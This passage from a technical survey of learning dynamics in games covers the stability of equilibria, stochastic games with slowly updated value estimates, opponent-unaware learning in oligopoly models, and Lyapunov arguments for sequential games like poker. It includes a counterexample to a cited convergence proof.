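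In the coordination game with payoffs 2 and 1, this gain is $3(p-\tfrac13)(q-\tfrac13)$ for both players. If both raise their probability of the first action, both gain, so the mixed equilibrium fails the test. In matching pennies, the gain is $4(p-\tfrac12)(q-\tfrac12)$ for one player and its negative for the other, so they never gain together. A uniformly stable mixed equilibrium cannot be bad for everyone in this sense, whereas a stable strict equilibrium can, as in the prisoner's dilemma.

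The converse fails in Jordan's game. With $d_i=x_i-\tfrac12$, the three gains are $-2d_1d_2$, $-2d_2d_3$ and $-2d_3d_1$. Their product is never positive, so the gains cannot all be positive, yet the replicator dynamic moves away from the equilibrium.

So and Ma also prove convergence for smoothed best replies, in which each player moves a small step towards a reply that puts some probability on every action. If the condition holds near the equilibrium, play converges to within any desired distance of it when the step is small enough, and the error after $T$ rounds is of order $T^{-1/2}$. If the condition fails at the equilibrium, some rules of this kind cannot get closer than a fixed distance, however small their steps. The theorems do not settle the case in which the condition holds at the equilibrium but not around it.

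### A set of equilibria created by rounding

Sometimes a set of equilibria arises because learning algorithms use finite lists of actions. In *Agentic Markets*, Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2025) consider two firms that each choose a quantity $a_i$ between 0 and 1 and earn $a_i\big(1-\tfrac12(a_1+a_2)\big)$. The only equilibrium is $(\tfrac23,\tfrac23)$, and gradient learning converges to it. If firms may choose only multiples of $\tfrac17$, there are three pure equilibria, $(\tfrac47,\tfrac57)$, $(\tfrac57,\tfrac47)$ and $(\tfrac57,\tfrac57)$. None is strict, so the usual stability tests for a single point fail. The paper describes applying LaSalle-type theorems for sets to such games as a challenging research direction.

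In this example the theory for potential games is enough. The function

$$\Phi=a_1+a_2-\tfrac12\big(a_1^2+a_2^2+a_1a_2\big)$$

is a potential for this game. On the grid, $\Phi$ is largest at exactly the three pure equilibria. The states at which its expected value is largest are those in which one firm chooses $\tfrac57$ and the other mixes $\tfrac47$ and $\tfrac57$ in any proportions. They form two edges that meet at $(\tfrac57,\tfrac57)$, and this set is asymptotically stable under the best-response dynamic. The method is harder to apply to markets without a potential.

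Even a single strict equilibrium doesn't guarantee convergence from every starting point. Bichler and colleagues prove this with a 3×3 game that has one strict equilibrium and a copy of matching pennies on each player's other two actions. A player who unilaterally leaves the copy gets a lower payoff than by losing in it, so play that starts near the copy stays there, as in the earlier closed block of matching pennies.

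### Values that change while players learn

In a stochastic game, the players' actions affect both their payoffs and the situation in which they will next meet. For example, today's prices may determine how many customers each firm has tomorrow. Let $r_s(a)$ be a player's payoff from the actions $a$ in situation $s$, let $P_{ss'}(a)$ be the probability that situation $s'$ follows, and let $\delta<1$ be the weight on the future. Given estimates $u_{s'}$ of what each situation is worth, the players in situation $s$ face an ordinary game with payoffs

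$$f_{s,u}(a)=(1-\delta)\,r_s(a)+\delta\sum_{s'}P_{ss'}(a)\,u_{s'}.$$

Baudin and Laraki (2022) explain in *Fictitious Play and Best-Response Dynamics* that a player's long-run payoff is not linear, or even concave, in the strategies for all situations taken together, so gradient methods are not guaranteed to work. The game above is linear in each player's mixture, but its payoffs change whenever the estimates of future payoffs change. Leslie et al. and Sayin et al. solved this problem for two-player zero-sum games in 2020, using rules in which players best-respond in the current game and adjust their estimates more slowly.

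A short calculation shows why the slower speed helps. Suppose that both players use the same estimates, that strategies in all situations move at speed 1, and that estimates move at speed $\varepsilon$ towards the payoffs of current play. Let $\bar V$ be the largest total possible gain in any situation, and let $E$ be the largest error in the estimates. If the estimates were fixed, $\bar V$ would fall like $e^{-t}$. If play were always in equilibrium, $E$ would fall like $e^{-\varepsilon(1-\delta)t}$, because an error of $E$ in the estimates changes the value of the game in each situation by at most $\delta E$. Each process disturbs the other. For $\delta=0.9$,

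$$\dot{\bar V}\le-\bar V+1.8\,\varepsilon\,(\bar V+1.9E),\qquad \dot E\le\varepsilon\,(\bar V-0.1E).$$

With $\varepsilon=\tfrac1{50}$, the sum $\bar V+40E$ falls whenever it is positive, so it is a Lyapunov function even though $\bar V$ and $E$ need not fall separately. The calculation does not prove convergence for $\varepsilon=1$, but Baudin and Laraki prove for continuous time that play converges to the set of equilibria even if strategies and estimates move at the same speed, both in zero-sum games and in games where all players have the same payoffs.

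For common payoffs, a different function works at equal speeds. Let $g_s=f_{s,u}(x_s)-u_s$ be the amount by which current play $x_s$ in situation $s$ beats its estimate. Under the best-response dynamic, $g_s$ changes at the rate

$$\dot g_s=(\text{sum of the players' possible gains in }s)+\delta\sum_{s'}P_{ss'}(x_s)\,g_{s'}-g_s.$$

The gains are never negative, so any negative values of $g_s$ fade at least as fast as $e^{-(1-\delta)t}$. Eventually the estimates hardly ever fall. Since they are bounded, they converge, and the players' possible gains have a finite total over time.

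Both arguments fail in games with more general payoffs. Even with fixed estimates, play may cycle, as in Shapley's game. Small errors in the estimates can also have large effects. Suppose two players get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and a lone cooperator gets 0. If a lone defector gets 2.99, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium. If the defector gets 3.01, the only equilibrium is mutual defection, where each player gets 1 instead of 3. Errors in the estimates therefore may not shrink, whereas in zero-sum games they do.

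To apply their results to play in rounds, Baudin and Laraki assume that every situation can recur whatever the players do, because players cannot learn about situations they stop visiting. In *Smooth Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games with Perturbed Payoffs and Unknown Transitions* (Baudin and Laraki, 2022), players start without knowing the payoffs or transition probabilities and observe payoffs with noise. The frequencies of their actions converge to equilibria of a slightly altered game that rewards randomising.

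The proof gives no rate of convergence. Even if play were always in equilibrium, the bound on $E$ implies that halving the error could take about a thousand times as many rounds, with steps of $1/n$ and $\delta=0.9$. Baudin and Laraki contrast their theorem with finite-time results for policy gradients, in which players follow the slope of their long-run payoff. Daskalakis and colleagues proved such a result in 2020 for zero-sum games that end with some probability in each round, provided one player learns faster than the other, and Leonardos and colleagues proved one in 2022 for games with common payoffs. Both results guarantee that play is close to equilibrium in some round within the time limit, but not necessarily in the last round.

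### Learning without noticing the opponents

In *Learning under Opponent Unawareness in Linear-Quadratic Stochastic Games*, Chu, Gao and Zhang (2026) study agents that do not know they have opponents. In their main example, firms choose quantities and the market price adjusts gradually. Each firm fits a linear model of the price to its own data and treats everything else as noise. It then chooses the best strategy for that model, adds small random variations to keep learning, and repeats the process over longer and longer periods.

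Every firm's model is wrong, but it is wrong in a useful way. If the other firms' quantities depend linearly on the price, the fitted coefficients absorb their effect, so each firm in fact plays a noisy best reply to the others' latest strategies. Suppose one round of exact best replies by all players reduces the distance to equilibrium by a factor $\zeta<1$. If $e_k$ is the distance after update $k$, then

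$$e_k\le\zeta e_{k-1}+\text{an error that shrinks with }k.$$

The distance to the equilibrium serves as a Lyapunov function, up to the error. If the random variations follow the standard schedule and the equilibrium is stable enough, this distance is of order $t^{-1/4}$ after $t$ periods, up to logarithmic factors. The theorem shows that, for any chosen probability below one, this bound holds with that probability from some finite time on. Simulations with two firms closely match the exponent. When the total quantity is public, the firms need about a sixth of the time.

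Further simulations drop one assumption at a time, with 200 runs in each case:

| Market | Assumption that fails | Price explodes | Strategies oscillate | Play converges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms | The price is stable under all permitted strategies | 52% | 0% | 48% |
| Four firms | One round of best replies brings play closer to equilibrium | 0% | 100% | 0% |

In the first market, the price is unbounded, so the usual argument that strategies lie in a compact set is not enough. In the second market, the computations suggest a single equilibrium, but play eventually alternates between two other points, each the best reply to the other.

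A simplified version in which the price adjusts at once shows how the alternation arises. With demand $p=40-2Q$, where $Q$ is total output, and the paper's cost function, a firm's best output falls by 0.4 units for each extra unit the others produce. If all four firms produce one unit above equilibrium, each responds to three extra units and ends up 1.2 units below equilibrium, then 1.44 above, and so on. In this simplified version, the instability comes from the size of the jumps. If each firm moved only halfway to its best reply, the one-unit excess would become a shortfall of 0.1 units, and play would converge. Longer learning periods don't help, because they make the estimates more accurate without making the jumps smaller.

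### Sequential games, noise and neural networks

In poker and other sequential games, players move in turn without seeing all earlier actions, and a strategy specifies a mixture at each decision point. Zhang and Stella (2026), in *Teaching an Old Dynamics New Tricks*, adapt the Brown–von Neumann–Nash dynamic to such games with two players and zero-sum payoffs. At each decision point, a player follows this dynamic at a speed proportional to the probability $\rho$ that the opponent's choices allow play to get there. Their proposed Lyapunov function adds up, over all decision points of both players,

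$$V=\tfrac12\sum_{\text{points}}\sum_a\big(\rho\,[\text{gain from }a]_+\big)^2.$$

*Stability of Sets of Equilibria in Game Dynamics* states that $V$ falls whenever play is not in equilibrium. This is false in the following game. Player 1 can stop, which gives both players 0, or continue to matching pennies, which player 1 wins if the coins match. Suppose player 1 continues with probability $\tfrac12$ and then shows heads with probability 0.51, while player 2 shows heads with probability 0.49. Then $V$ is about 0.00026 and rises at a rate of 0.00009. In ordinary matching pennies, the effects of the players' moves on each other's gains cancel. Here they do not, because $\rho$ is 1 at player 1's coin but only $\tfrac12$ at player 2's. Also weighting each term by the player's own probability of reaching the decision point restores the cancellation near equilibrium in this example, but a general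 proof would have to allow for changes in that probability. The paper's convergence theorems for sequential games therefore lack a valid proof, although they may still be true. The problem does not arise when each player has only one decision point.

For these simpler games, Zhang and Stella also study noisy payoffs. In stochastic approximation, small steps average out errors with mean zero, but this dynamic responds only to positive gains. Suppose an action earns exactly the average payoff, and the player sees an error of $+0.1$ or $-0.1$ with equal probability. The rule counts the first error as a gain and ignores the second, so the average gain it uses is 0.05 instead of zero. Smaller steps do not remove this bias. The theorem therefore guarantees convergence only to a neighbourhood of the equilibria. The size of this neighbourhood, measured by $V$, is proportional to the standard deviation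 of the noise. The expected value of $V$ falls like $t^{-2/3}$ until it reaches that level.

Large games have too many decision points for a table of probabilities, so Zhang and Stella also test a version with three neural networks, which represent the strategy, the payoffs and the probabilities of reaching each point. In two small poker games with fixed stakes, this version learned about as well as an established method that adds a penalty term to the payoffs. When the stakes changed during training, it stayed closer to equilibrium than that method did. These results come from simulation, and the theorems do not cover the networks.

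The Lyapunov method can tolerate imperfect networks if their errors are uniformly small. Suppose the intended motion satisfies $\dot V\le-V$, the actual velocity differs from the intended one by at most $\varepsilon$ at every state, and $V$ changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. Then $\dot V\le-V+L\varepsilon$, so play approaches the set where $V\le L\varepsilon$. Training alone does not guarantee such a bound, because a network learns mostly from the states that current play reaches, and an opponent's change of strategy can lead play to states that were rare in its training.
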